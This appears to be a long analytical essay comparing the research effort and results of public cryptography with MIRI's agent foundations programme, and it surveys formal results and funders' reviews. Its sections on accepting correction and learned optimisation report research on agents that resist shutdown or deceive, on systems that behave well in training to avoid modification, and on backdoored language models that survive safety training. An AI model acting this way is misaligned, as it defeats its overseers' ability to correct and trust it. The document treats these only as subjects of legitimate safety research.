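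Ellis wondered whether the same could work for written messages. One night in bed he found a proof that it could in principle, using impossibly large look-up tables, and circulated it within the agency in January 1970. He was weak in number theory and left the practical version to others. Cocks supplied one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (November 1973), which describes RSA with N, the product of the two primes, as the exponent. Two months later Malcolm Williamson found a different method, and after that he found the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976.

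GCHQ took almost four years to get from the idea to a workable scheme. The public researchers, who didn't know about GCHQ's work, took about two years, from Diffie's idea in May 1975 to the RSA memo of April 1977.

Publication can therefore come several years after discovery. It's much less clear that GCHQ was ahead on the definition of security. Like any deterministic scheme, Cocks's method would fail Goldwasser and Micali's test, since with N = 77 it always encrypts 5 as 3. Ellis doesn't mention a definition, but that is weak evidence that GCHQ lacked one, because he had decided to leave out any technique that wasn't already public. He does say that GCHQ had not anticipated Merkle and Hellman's knapsack scheme, which turned out to be weak.

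No outsider can say how many researcher-years (one person working full time for one year) governments spent on cryptography between 1949 and 1982. This matters less than it might seem for judging how fast the public field worked, because its researchers couldn't build on results they had never seen. Some knowledge from government work did reach them, though. Shannon's theory came out of his wartime work, and Feistel brought his Air Force experience to IBM.

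### How many public cryptographers there were

The first CRYPTO conference, held in Santa Barbara in August 1981, gives some idea of the size of the public field shortly before the definition of semantic security appeared. dblp's *1st CRYPTO 1981* lists 40 contributions by 52 people. Some of them spoke about hardware, the market for security products or export rules. Neither Goldwasser nor Micali is on the list, and other cryptographers will be missing from it too.

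Suppose there were five active public researchers in 1976 and the number rose steadily to 52 in 1981. That comes to about 170 researcher-years if they all worked on cryptography full time, or about 85 if they all worked on it half time.

Diffie's description is the only evidence for the years before 1976. If "barren" means at most one full-time researcher a year up to 1966, and the trickle after that means two to ten a year, the period before 1976 adds 18 to 108 researcher-years. That brings the total since 1949 to roughly 100 to 280.

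One could also count only the people whose public work led to the definition. There were thirteen: Diffie, Hellman, Merkle, Rivest, Shamir, Adleman, Rabin, Lipton, Blum, Brassard, Yao, Goldwasser and Micali. If each spent between a quarter and half of their time on it for six years, the total is only 20 to 40 researcher-years. But we can draw up this list only because we know which work succeeded, so it leaves out everyone who tried something that failed.

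### When agent foundations began

The start date of agent foundations is just as disputable. According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, three people founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. It published its first research agenda in 2014. As of 2026, agent foundations is 26, 13 or 12 years old, depending on which event counts as the start.

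The year 2000 is the least convincing of these start dates, since an organisation can exist long before it has a research programme. People who want the field to look slow will still prefer it, just as those who want the same for cryptography will start in 1945.

### Who has worked on it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the full-time staff of 70 technical AI safety organisations. It places four of them under agent foundations: MIRI with ten people until 2024, CORAL with two since 2017, Dovetail Research with five since 2022 and Orthogonal with one since 2023. It lists the Alignment Research Center, with four people since 2021, under theoretical research, but one could reasonably count it as agent foundations too.

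The author calls the estimates an intuitive guess, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The analysis also assumes that each organisation has always been the size it is now, or the size it was when it closed, so it gives MIRI ten researchers in 2000, the year its three founders set it up. When a reader objected that the 2015 estimate for the whole field was too high, the author agreed and blamed this assumption. Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years had gone up since the previous edition, and suggested that the current count might be too low by half or more because people go unnoticed at first. Independent researchers and academics are the most likely to be missing.

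If we take the staff numbers as they stand, agent foundations used about 140 researcher-years from 2014 to the end of 2025, or 160 with the Alignment Research Center. If we more cautiously halve every organisation's size, leave out the Alignment Research Center and stop counting MIRI after 2020, when it began to scale back its research, the total is about 55.

### What the money suggests

MIRI's budgets offer a check on these figures. MIRI (2018) reported spending $2.1 million in 2017 and about $3.5 million in 2018, mostly on researchers' salaries. MIRI (2024) reported yearly expenses of between $5.4 million and $7.7 million from 2019 to 2023, with the highest in 2020 and the lowest in 2022. In total, it spent between $35 million and $42 million over those seven years.

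If we assume one person costs $200,000 a year including overheads, this would pay for 175 to 210 person-years of work. Ten researchers would have supplied 70. The money also paid for managers, recruiters, offices and engineers on other projects and, from 2023, for communications and governance work. So 175 to 210 person-years is an upper limit, probably far above the time people spent on agent foundations.

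Higher spending didn't readily bring in more researchers, either. MIRI spent two-thirds more in 2018 than in 2017, but by November it had added only two research staff towards a goal of ten by the end of 2019. It was hiring much more slowly for agent foundations than for its newer projects.

### Research that MIRI kept to itself

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. Nate Soares gave several reasons. Explaining half-finished ideas takes time that researchers could spend on new ones. A better understanding of how to aim an AI system might also help people build more powerful ones, and it's hard to tell in advance which insights will do so. Researchers who worried about this had been holding back even in their own thinking, and they said they could think more freely at closed retreats.

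He expected the drawbacks to be substantial. Outsiders would give less feedback, recruits would be harder to find and assess, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. Anyone now trying to measure the field's productivity has the same difficulty as those donors. For example, he wrote that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an agent can trust a successor it builds, and that the paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

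Much of the undisclosed work belonged to a newer programme, in which engineers wrote software to test ideas about transparent alternatives to today's machine learning. Nate described it as approaching the same sort of problem from new angles, so one could count it as agent foundations or leave it out. MIRI also continued its work on embedded agency and still published some of it.

This gap is smaller than the one in cryptography, because MIRI's accounts limit how many people can have been involved, and nobody has comparable figures for the NSA or GCHQ. Important results could still be unpublished, as Cocks's result was for twenty-four years. But MIRI announced the new programme in 2017 and began to scale back its research about three years later, in late 2020, which it would hardly have done if it had thought a solution was close.

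### The two efforts side by side

The table gives rounded figures. Those for cryptography leave out all classified work, and those for agent foundations stop at the end of 2025.

| Effort | Calendar years | Researcher-years | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography, 1945–1982 | 37 | Unknown | The early work was classified |
| Cryptography, 1949–1982 | 33 | 100–280 | 0–1 people a year to 1966, 2–10 from 1967 to 1975, then as in the next row |
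| Cryptography, 1976–1982 | 6 | 85–170 | Growth from 5 to 52 people, working half to full time |
| Cryptography, 1976–1982, thirteen main contributors | 6 | 20–40 | A quarter to half of their time |
| Cryptography, 1949–1991 | 42 | At least 330–750 | The field stays at 52 people after 1981, although it really grew |
| Agent foundations from 2000 | 26 | 70–300 | Low: one person a year before 2014. High: MIRI always had ten |
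| Agent foundations from 2013 | 13 | 60–170 | As in the next row, with one more year of MIRI |
| Agent foundations from 2014 | 12 | 55–160 | Low: half-size organisations, MIRI to 2020. High: full size, with the Alignment Research Center |
| Agent foundations from 2014, ceiling | 12 | Up to 300 | All of MIRI's spending from 2017 to 2023 went on the field |

The public effort to define encryption lasted fifteen years, not three decades, even if we start with the trickle of papers after *The Codebreakers*. Most of the people joined in the last six years. This helps the critics' case, because agent foundations has already had twice as many years as cryptography's active phase, whichever start date we use for agent foundations.

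Defenders of agent foundations have a stronger case when we count effort instead of years. Since 2014, the field has had between a third and about twice as many researcher-years as public cryptography had from 1976 to 1982. These estimates are too rough to show that it has had an unfair share of attention, or that it has had hardly any. Counting only cryptography's thirteen main contributors gives 20 to 40 researcher-years, which a critic could cite, but nobody can make the same selection for agent foundations because nobody yet knows which of its ideas will matter. Including the people who built complexity theory would raise cryptography's total considerably.

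The two fields also grew at very different rates, even if the headcounts are off by a factor of two. Public cryptography went from a handful of researchers to more than fifty in five years. Eleven years after its first agenda, agent foundations had eight people in the organisations that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists, out of about 600 in technical AI safety. The figure of 600 depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts more than 500 people on a single approach, which adjusts the outputs of existing models.

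Diffie said cryptography grew because newcomers could work on a problem whose solution others would recognise. Agent foundations had no such entry point in 2018. MIRI generally recruited agent foundations researchers from people its staff already knew through online forums, visits and summer programmes. Nate wrote that until the newer projects began, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire a rather unusual kind of mathematician.

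## What has agent foundations produced since 2013?

The 2014 agenda divided the work into six topics. Four concern how to design an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and reasoning about more capable successors. The other two are error tolerance (being able to correct an agent after building it badly) and value specification (giving it good goals). We begin with the problem of successors because it produced a formal result a year before the agenda appeared, and the theorem behind that result comes up again in decision theory.

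### Trusting a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, and Marcello Herreshoff considered a machine that may act only after proving that the action is safe. Its goal is to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule and reasons in the same formal system, S. The machine can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because if it could foresee them, the successor wouldn't be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The machine can establish that the successor will act only when S proves the action safe, but it still needs to know that any action S proves safe really is safe.

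Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, prevents it from knowing this. If □A stands for "S proves A", the theorem is:

If S proves (□A → A), then S proves A.

So S can prove "if S can prove A, then A is true" only when it can already prove A, a limit called the Löbian obstacle. A system that could prove that conditional for every A would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent in S to "if S proves L, then A". If S proves L, it also proves that it proves L, since checking a proof is mechanical. S then has proofs of both □L → A and □L, which together give a proof of A. This argument can be carried out inside S, so S proves □L → □A. Assuming S also proves □A → A, it proves □L → A, which is equivalent to L. So S proves L, and therefore A.

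A machine can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. If S+1 is S plus an axiom that S is reliable, a machine using S+1 can approve one using S. But each generation is then weaker than the last, and a machine that starts ten levels up runs out of levels after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this loss. One uses an endless series of equally strong systems, where a machine using one system can trust a successor using the next. But these systems also prove that standard set theory contains a contradiction, and as far as anyone knows, it doesn't. The other adds an unknown number k that drops by one with each generation. We can see from outside the system that k may be as large as we like, but it's unclear what k would mean for a real machine.

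The mathematician Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, worked on a different repair and discussed it at a MIRI workshop. Weaver explains why it isn't enough to let the machine act on "S proves A" as well as on A. The machine might prove "either A, or S proves A", which should justify the action, but it may be unable to derive either half. He added a predicate for statements that one could rationally assert. Its rules let the machine go from A to "A is assertible" but not back, which avoids Löb's theorem. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver also proved that if the arithmetic it starts from is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

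*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. These logics underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. The paper offers two replacements.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a version closer to current practice, in which an AI system proposes changes to itself and an automated gate accepts or rejects them. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. For any such gate, one can write a program that runs the gate on its own code, then fails its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Making the gate random or hiding its code doesn't restore the guarantee.

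Time limits on the tests and a limit on the number of proposals make a reliable gate possible, but it is reliable only relative to the timed score. Moser and colleagues show how this score can mislead, using a program that solves six tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. With each update, the program becomes fast enough at one task but loses the ability to solve another. The gate approves three such updates, which raise the timed score to 3 but reduce the number of tasks the program can solve from six to three. Their paper cites the 2013 work on successors as related but bases its proofs on older results in computability theory.

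### Decisions that others can predict

To choose the best action, an agent has to compare what would happen under each. But a deterministic program will take only one of them, and Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that nobody had a satisfactory account of what "would happen" if it took another. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. If both players cooperate, they get $2 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $3 and the other gets nothing. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and concludes that defecting gains it $1 either way, so both players defect and get $1. Yet the copy always makes the same choice as the agent, so the only possible outcomes are $2 each or $1 each. It's harder to say what follows if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or matches the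 agent's choice only 98% of the time.

Mihály Bárász and colleagues made progress on a special case in 2014 by letting programs read each other's code. Their simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. Let A be the statement that both cooperate. If A is provable (□A), each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. So □A → A is provable, and by Löb's theorem so is A.

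The two programs needn't be identical to cooperate. In earlier solutions, programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so a single extra space in the code could prevent cooperation. FairBot also can't be exploited, since it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it cooperates needlessly with programs that cooperate with everyone. A more complicated program, PrudentBot, exploits those programs while still cooperating with FairBot.

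These results assume unlimited time to search for proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources and showed that they can still cooperate if the limits are high enough. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld, who was not part of MIRI, published a simpler program that simulates its opponent instead of searching for proofs. It occasionally cooperates without running the simulation, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

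In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a more general rule, functional decision theory. An agent following it picks the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best results, given that anyone who runs or accurately predicts that procedure will get the same output. In one example, a man in Damascus knows that Death has predicted where he will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. If he reasons causally, he can't settle on a choice, because leaving for Aleppo looks better whenever he expects to stay, and staying looks better whenever he expects to leave. Under functional decision theory, he reasons that Death's prediction will match whatever he chooses, so the journey gains him nothing and he stays. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein published a defence of the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. The theory still lacks a general method for working out what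 else would be different if a procedure had a different output. The 2014 agenda had already listed this as an open problem, called logical counterfactuals.

Abram Demski, who left MIRI in 2024, has since connected decision theory with the problem of successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport ask when an agent would not want to modify itself. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if the coin lands tails it gives you $100, provided you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but once you've seen heads, paying only loses you $10. An agent that decides afresh after seeing heads will refuse, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself to pay. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent does what it would have wanted to commit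 to in advance, so it pays.

Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. Their short proof shows that for any policy involving self-modification, another policy behaves the same way from the start and is therefore just as good. They call the result unsatisfying because no agent could realistically plan its response to every situation in a single calculation, and an agent that did would never have to trust a later version of itself whose choices it couldn't foresee.

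Demski and colleagues therefore consider an agent that makes each choice separately, as a realistic one would have to. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there's an 80% chance that its other self presses red, then pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2, so it may press red both times and get $5 instead of $10. The second theorem assumes that such failures don't happen. Demski and colleagues object that this comes close to assuming the agent's decisions are good, when the aim was to explain why the agent could trust them. They go on to try more realistic assumptions.

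All these results are mathematical sketches, and Demski and colleagues say tiling theorems are a long way from yielding significant practical advice. They also still describe Löb's theorem as a significant obstacle for agents that reason logically, despite the solution Soares announced in 2018.

### Probabilities for mathematical claims

Someone with complete plans of an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes may still not know which chute it will be, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, since it assumes that anyone who knows the plans also knows everything that follows from them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of reasonable probabilities for someone who hasn't finished the calculation, but in 2014 they thought it unclear which properties such probabilities should or could have. One attractive proposal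 by Hutter and colleagues had turned out to be impossible to approximate by computer.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues answered with the logical induction criterion in 2016. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for it. Traders are efficient programs that can use any strategy to buy and sell shares, while a separate process gradually proves theorems. Prices meet the criterion if no trader can gain without limit while risking only a bounded amount.

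The criterion implies many of the properties people had wanted separately. For example, if a statement and its negation together cost only 90 cents forever, a trader could keep buying both, and each pair would be worth $1 whichever turned out to be true. So the two prices must add up to $1 in the long run. If the reasoner has no time to compute some very distant digits of π, and no efficient program can detect a pattern in them, its probability that such a digit is a 7 must settle near 10%. The reasoner also learns to predict the results of many calculations well before anyone could finish them.

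Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. In outline, the program goes through all possible traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one. Every day it sets prices at which this combined trader can make at most a tiny profit, however the statements turn out. But the program is far too slow to use, and the criterion guarantees good behaviour only eventually, with no general bound on how long that takes. In his 2018 update, Nate called logical inductors a hint about how probabilistic reasoning about mathematics works, rather than a full answer.

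According to MIRI's 2016 review, the result also helped with trust between agents, an area where the institute had seen no major advance since late 2012 and had planned to do less work. A logical inductor can assign reasonable probabilities to statements about its own future beliefs without running into paradox, which solved several outstanding tiling problems. Outside MIRI, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer worked with Demski to adapt the idea from beliefs to decisions, and published a theory of bounded rational choice in 2023.

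In 2016 Vanessa Kosoy, then a MIRI research associate, took an approach closer to modern cryptography. She looked for the best estimates that efficient programs could make of quantities too hard to compute. An estimator is optimal if no other efficient program has a noticeably smaller average squared error. Goldwasser and Micali's definition also sets its standard by what any efficient program could achieve.

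### Models of a world that contains the modeller

The agenda's questions about realistic world-models were how an agent should learn about an environment it is part of, and how it can find what its goals refer to when its model changes.

One difficulty is self-reference. If two agents predict each other perfectly, each has to simulate the other simulating it, without end. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above p, even if the program consults the oracle itself. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. A program might ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no can be right. But if the oracle answers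 yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

They proved that such an oracle exists and that agents who use it to maximise their expected reward reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve an old problem in game theory, that of finding a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class their opponents use. In 2025 Leike and Taylor, with Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, extended the solution to a wider range of games. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but some can approximate one ever more closely.

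Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, first published as a series of posts in 2018, reorganised the open problems under four headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Robust delegation covers trust in successors as well as human trust in AI. Subsystem alignment asks how to stop parts of an agent from pursuing goals of their own. The series lists problems rather than solutions, and it draws on many of the results above.

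The last heading was quite influential outside agent foundations. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, argued that training could produce a system that searches for ways to achieve some goal of its own, and that the system might behave well in training only to avoid being changed. Hubinger later joined the AI company Anthropic, where in 2024 he and many colleagues trained language models to behave badly when their input contained a trigger. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour.

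Kosoy has concentrated on another consequence of an agent being smaller than the world, which is that it can't hold a complete description of the world. This is a problem for ordinary Bayesian learning, which works best if one of the learner's hypotheses is true. In 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose every second bit in a sequence is 0 and the bits in between follow a pattern too complicated to learn. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn the rule about the zeros and assume nothing about the other bits. It then picks the policy with the best expected result in the worst case its hypothesis allows.

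Infra-Bayesianism is part of what Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to prove how well agents of a given kind will do. In 2024, for example, she proved a limit on the losses of a learner that repeatedly chooses among options whose outcomes it can describe only by sets of probability distributions. The theorem covers a fairly simple class of problems. A guarantee about an agent acting in the real world, where its mistakes may be irreversible, would need much more.

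Garrabrant's finite factored sets, from 2021, are a way to infer which things come before others. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a newspaper's report of whether it rained is wrong 10% of the time, regardless of the weather. You have a table of how often each combination occurs but don't know whether the rain or the report came first. Rain is independent of whether the report is wrong, but the report's content isn't, since 70% of wrong reports say it rained and only 30% of correct ones do. Garrabrant would treat the rain and the error as basic factors. The rain depends on one factor and the report on both, so the rain comes first. This assumes the independence isn't a coincidence.

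His general theorem is that two variables depend on entirely separate factors exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. In 2024 he and five co-authors, including the computer scientist Holger Dell, developed this into an alternative to the usual cause-and-effect diagrams. It can handle variables that are exact functions of one another, which those diagrams handle badly.

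John Wentworth and David Lorell study the problem that the diamond-maximising machine faced when its physics changed, which is when two different models of the world must contain the same concept. From 2023 to 2025 they developed an answer called the natural latent, a hidden variable that meets two conditions. Once you know the variable, learning one part of the data doesn't help you predict the others, and you can still work out the variable if any one part is missing. The bias of a coin tossed a thousand times is a good approximation. Given the bias, the tosses are independent, and you can estimate the bias almost as well from any 999 tosses as from all thousand.

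They proved that if two agents make the same predictions about the data and both use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's, even if their models look nothing alike inside. The result holds approximately if the conditions hold approximately. The proof doesn't establish whether diamonds, or the things people care about, satisfy the conditions.

Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher, published a related theory called condensation in 2025. It treats concepts as a way to store information in separate pieces so that you need to read only a few of them to answer a question about part of the world. Eisenstat proved, roughly, that if two such arrangements are both close to the most economical one, their pieces correspond. Like natural latents, this gives some reason to expect different minds to arrive at similar concepts.

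### Accepting correction

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein called an agent corrigible if it reasons as though it might be flawed and lets people change it, but they had no formal definition. Penalising deception doesn't solve the problem, since the agent still has a reason to deceive people in ways the penalty doesn't cover.

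The agenda's partial solution was Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference. Suppose an agent expects a score of 10 if it keeps running and 3 if someone presses its off switch. If its designers add 7 points whenever someone presses the switch, the agent gains nothing by preventing that, but it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working or by fitting one to any successor it builds.

In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied a narrower problem, whether a learning system that people repeatedly interrupt will learn to avoid interruptions. They found that Q-learning, a standard method, does not, and that a small change prevents another method from doing so. That year MIRI published a second agenda that put more emphasis on machine learning and on error tolerance, but it rated its progress on error tolerance as "limited" in both 2015 and 2016.

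Most of the recent theorems come from outside MIRI. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that agents whose preferences satisfy a few innocuous-looking conditions will often try to get their off switch pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must give up a lot to do so. He suggests dropping one of the conditions and training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which they are switched off at different times.

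In 2025 Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University ranked an agent's objectives so that obeying the off switch always comes before the task. He proved that such an agent is corrigible in a formal game with an off switch, including over many rounds. But he proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever violate corrigibility. In both cases, the model already specifies what counts as the switch. It's harder to get a system to learn what the switch is and what counts as interfering with it.

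### Learning what people value

Value specification was the least formal part of the agenda. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody could write down everything people care about, so a system would have to learn it from examples. But the same examples can fit many different goals. If a system sees many happy people labelled as good, the simplest lesson may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and it might then build smiling mechanical dolls. They wanted systems that detect what their examples leave undecided and ask about it. They also wanted a way to infer someone's preferences from a model of that person, even though people make mistakes and are part of the world the system is modelling.

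MIRI planned to focus more on this in 2016 but rated its progress "weak-to-modest". Researchers at Berkeley produced a better-known formal model that year, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows at first.

In 2018 David Manheim and Garrabrant classified four ways that optimising a measure can defeat its purpose. The highest scorer on a test may have been partly lucky. A relationship that holds in ordinary cases may break down in extreme ones. Someone may raise the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a school teaches only the test. Other people may also manipulate the measure for their own ends. The classification helps diagnose failures but doesn't specify a goal that would avoid them.

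Orthogonal, a small agent foundations group, has tried to specify such a goal directly. Its proposal, QACI, defines the goal mathematically as what a particular person would answer after a long, idealised process of reflection. A system would first have to locate that person in a complete mathematical model of the world, so the proposal depends on unsolved problems in world-modelling.

### Results and outside use

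A result counts as used in the table if people outside the programme have built on it in their own theory or experiments. Citations appear separately. Some of the people listed worked with members of the programme.

| Result | Year | Kind | Outside use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle | 2013 | Impossibility | Yes: Weaver and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. Moser and colleagues cite it |
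| Cooperation between programs that read each other's code | 2014, limited resources 2016 | Theorem | Yes: Oesterheld's simulating program |
| Reflective oracles | 2015 | Definition and theorem | Yes: Leike and Hutter, with current or former MIRI researchers |
| Logical induction | 2016 | Definition and theorem | Yes: Oesterheld and Conitzer, with Demski |
| Optimal estimators | 2016 | Definition and theorems | No well-known case |
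| Functional decision theory | 2017 | Partial definition | Philosophers discuss it, but no well-known application |
| Varieties of Goodhart's law | 2018 | Problem list | Moser and colleagues cite it |
| *Embedded Agency* | 2018 | Problem list | Mainly through work on learned optimisation |
| Learned optimisation | 2019 | Problem list | Yes: experiments at Anthropic |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | Definition and theorems | No well-known case |
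| Finite factored sets | 2021 | Definition and theorem | Yes: Dell, with Garrabrant and others |
| Natural latents | 2023–2025 | Definition and theorem | No well-known case |
| Updateless agents that don't modify themselves | 2025 | Theorems, in sketch form | No well-known case |
| Condensation | 2025 | Definition and theorems | No well-known case |
| Thornley's shutdown theorems | 2024 | Impossibility | Came from outside MIRI; Demski and colleagues cite his work |
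| Nayebi's ranked objectives | 2025 | Theorem and impossibility | Came from outside MIRI |

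## How have reviewers and its own researchers judged the pace?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project run by staff from the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to decide how much money to give MIRI. It found MIRI's research hard to judge because MIRI worked outside academia, on problems that fitted no established subfield, and few people had the background to assess the work. So Open Philanthropy organised a review.

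The funder asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months and received five. Four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Four of the five results had been written up, and two of the funder's technical advisors read each of those. The four advisors who took part were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about a hundred hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The advisors and the decision-makers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

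The fifth result was logical induction. MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. Christiano and Dewey reviewed it after hearing a presentation.

The reviewers generally thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that checks proofs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Opinions on Vanessa Kosoy's draft about optimal estimates varied widely. The advisors thought the work as a whole was about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, and that a student with a supervisor would have produced substantially more.

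Most of them also doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years (by 2036).

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, and much of its reasoning had little to do with the five results. It wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing about the risks of AI, increase the variety of approaches in the field and compensate staff for the time they spent on the review. It was also unsure of its verdict, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisors, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

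### Was the comparison with a student fair?

MIRI's research team grew from three people to six during 2015, so it probably put around seven researcher-years into those eighteen months. The advisors rated only five selected results, not everything the team had done, so comparing that total with one to three years of a student's work may make the team look less productive than it was. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped with. The paper on reflective oracles, which he co-wrote, was not among the five.

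A donor who knew the mathematics PhD students at Oxford called the comparison "bemusingly unfair". He found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of the most talented of those students, but thought the wording implied a much lower standard. He also objected that stating a problem technically is often the hard part and solving it may then be easy, and that laying the groundwork for a new field takes longer than filling in the details of an established one, with or without a supervisor.

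One of the advisors replied that the reviewers had cared about groundwork too, and quoted from their reports. One reviewer asked why MIRI's researchers chose these properties for their probabilities, and complained that a paper motivated by limited computing power didn't discuss how much computation anything takes. Another criticised a paper about predicting the results of calculations when the feedback arrives late. The reviewer couldn't see why the delay should matter if the calculations are all of one type, and said that if there are several types, the predictor needs information to tell them apart, which the model didn't provide.

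The donor conceded that these were criticisms of the theory, not just of the proofs' difficulty. He still disagreed with Open Philanthropy about what to infer from unclear writing. He was inclined to assume that MIRI had useful ideas but explained them badly. He thought Open Philanthropy suspected that if nobody could clearly explain the work's value, it might not have much value.

In a reply published by MIRI (2016), Nate Soares called the criticisms generally reasonable but thought the reviewers had underrated two of the papers. The reviewers had found the results unimportant and the direction unpromising, but those papers had led directly to logical induction. Soares suggested that if the reviewers couldn't see that potential, MIRI may have explained it badly, or perhaps nobody could have judged it from the papers alone.

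Before the review, MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that's right, the bad reviews are weak evidence, because good work would have received them too. The praise for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper counts somewhat against this, since it shows an outsider with the right background could be impressed by a MIRI paper.

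A member of MIRI's board defended the work on more general grounds, using Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences begin. She argued that in a young field, even good work can only interest many researchers without getting them to agree on its value. Agreement comes later, sometimes after years of technical work. Her argument is a good reason not to treat disagreement among reviewers as proof of failure, but it's less useful for deciding what to fund, because an unsuccessful new field would look much the same.

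### Dewey's ten per cent

In 2017 Dewey published his own analysis of the agenda's four topics on designing reliable agents, which he described as a snapshot of his views and not the last word. He asked how much a mature theory of such agents would help, so his answer didn't depend on how long researchers would take to develop one.

He thought a mature theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe advanced AI if they did relatively little other safety research. He expected other research to go ahead, so he lowered this to about 10%. He was most hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and thought that if this worked, agent foundations would have little to add.

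His main doubt was whether the theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in such a system. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner was very close to what MIRI wanted, but it didn't seem to have helped in these ways either. If the approach was going to work for advanced AI, he expected some early results to apply to existing AI, and an example of that would have done the most to change his mind.

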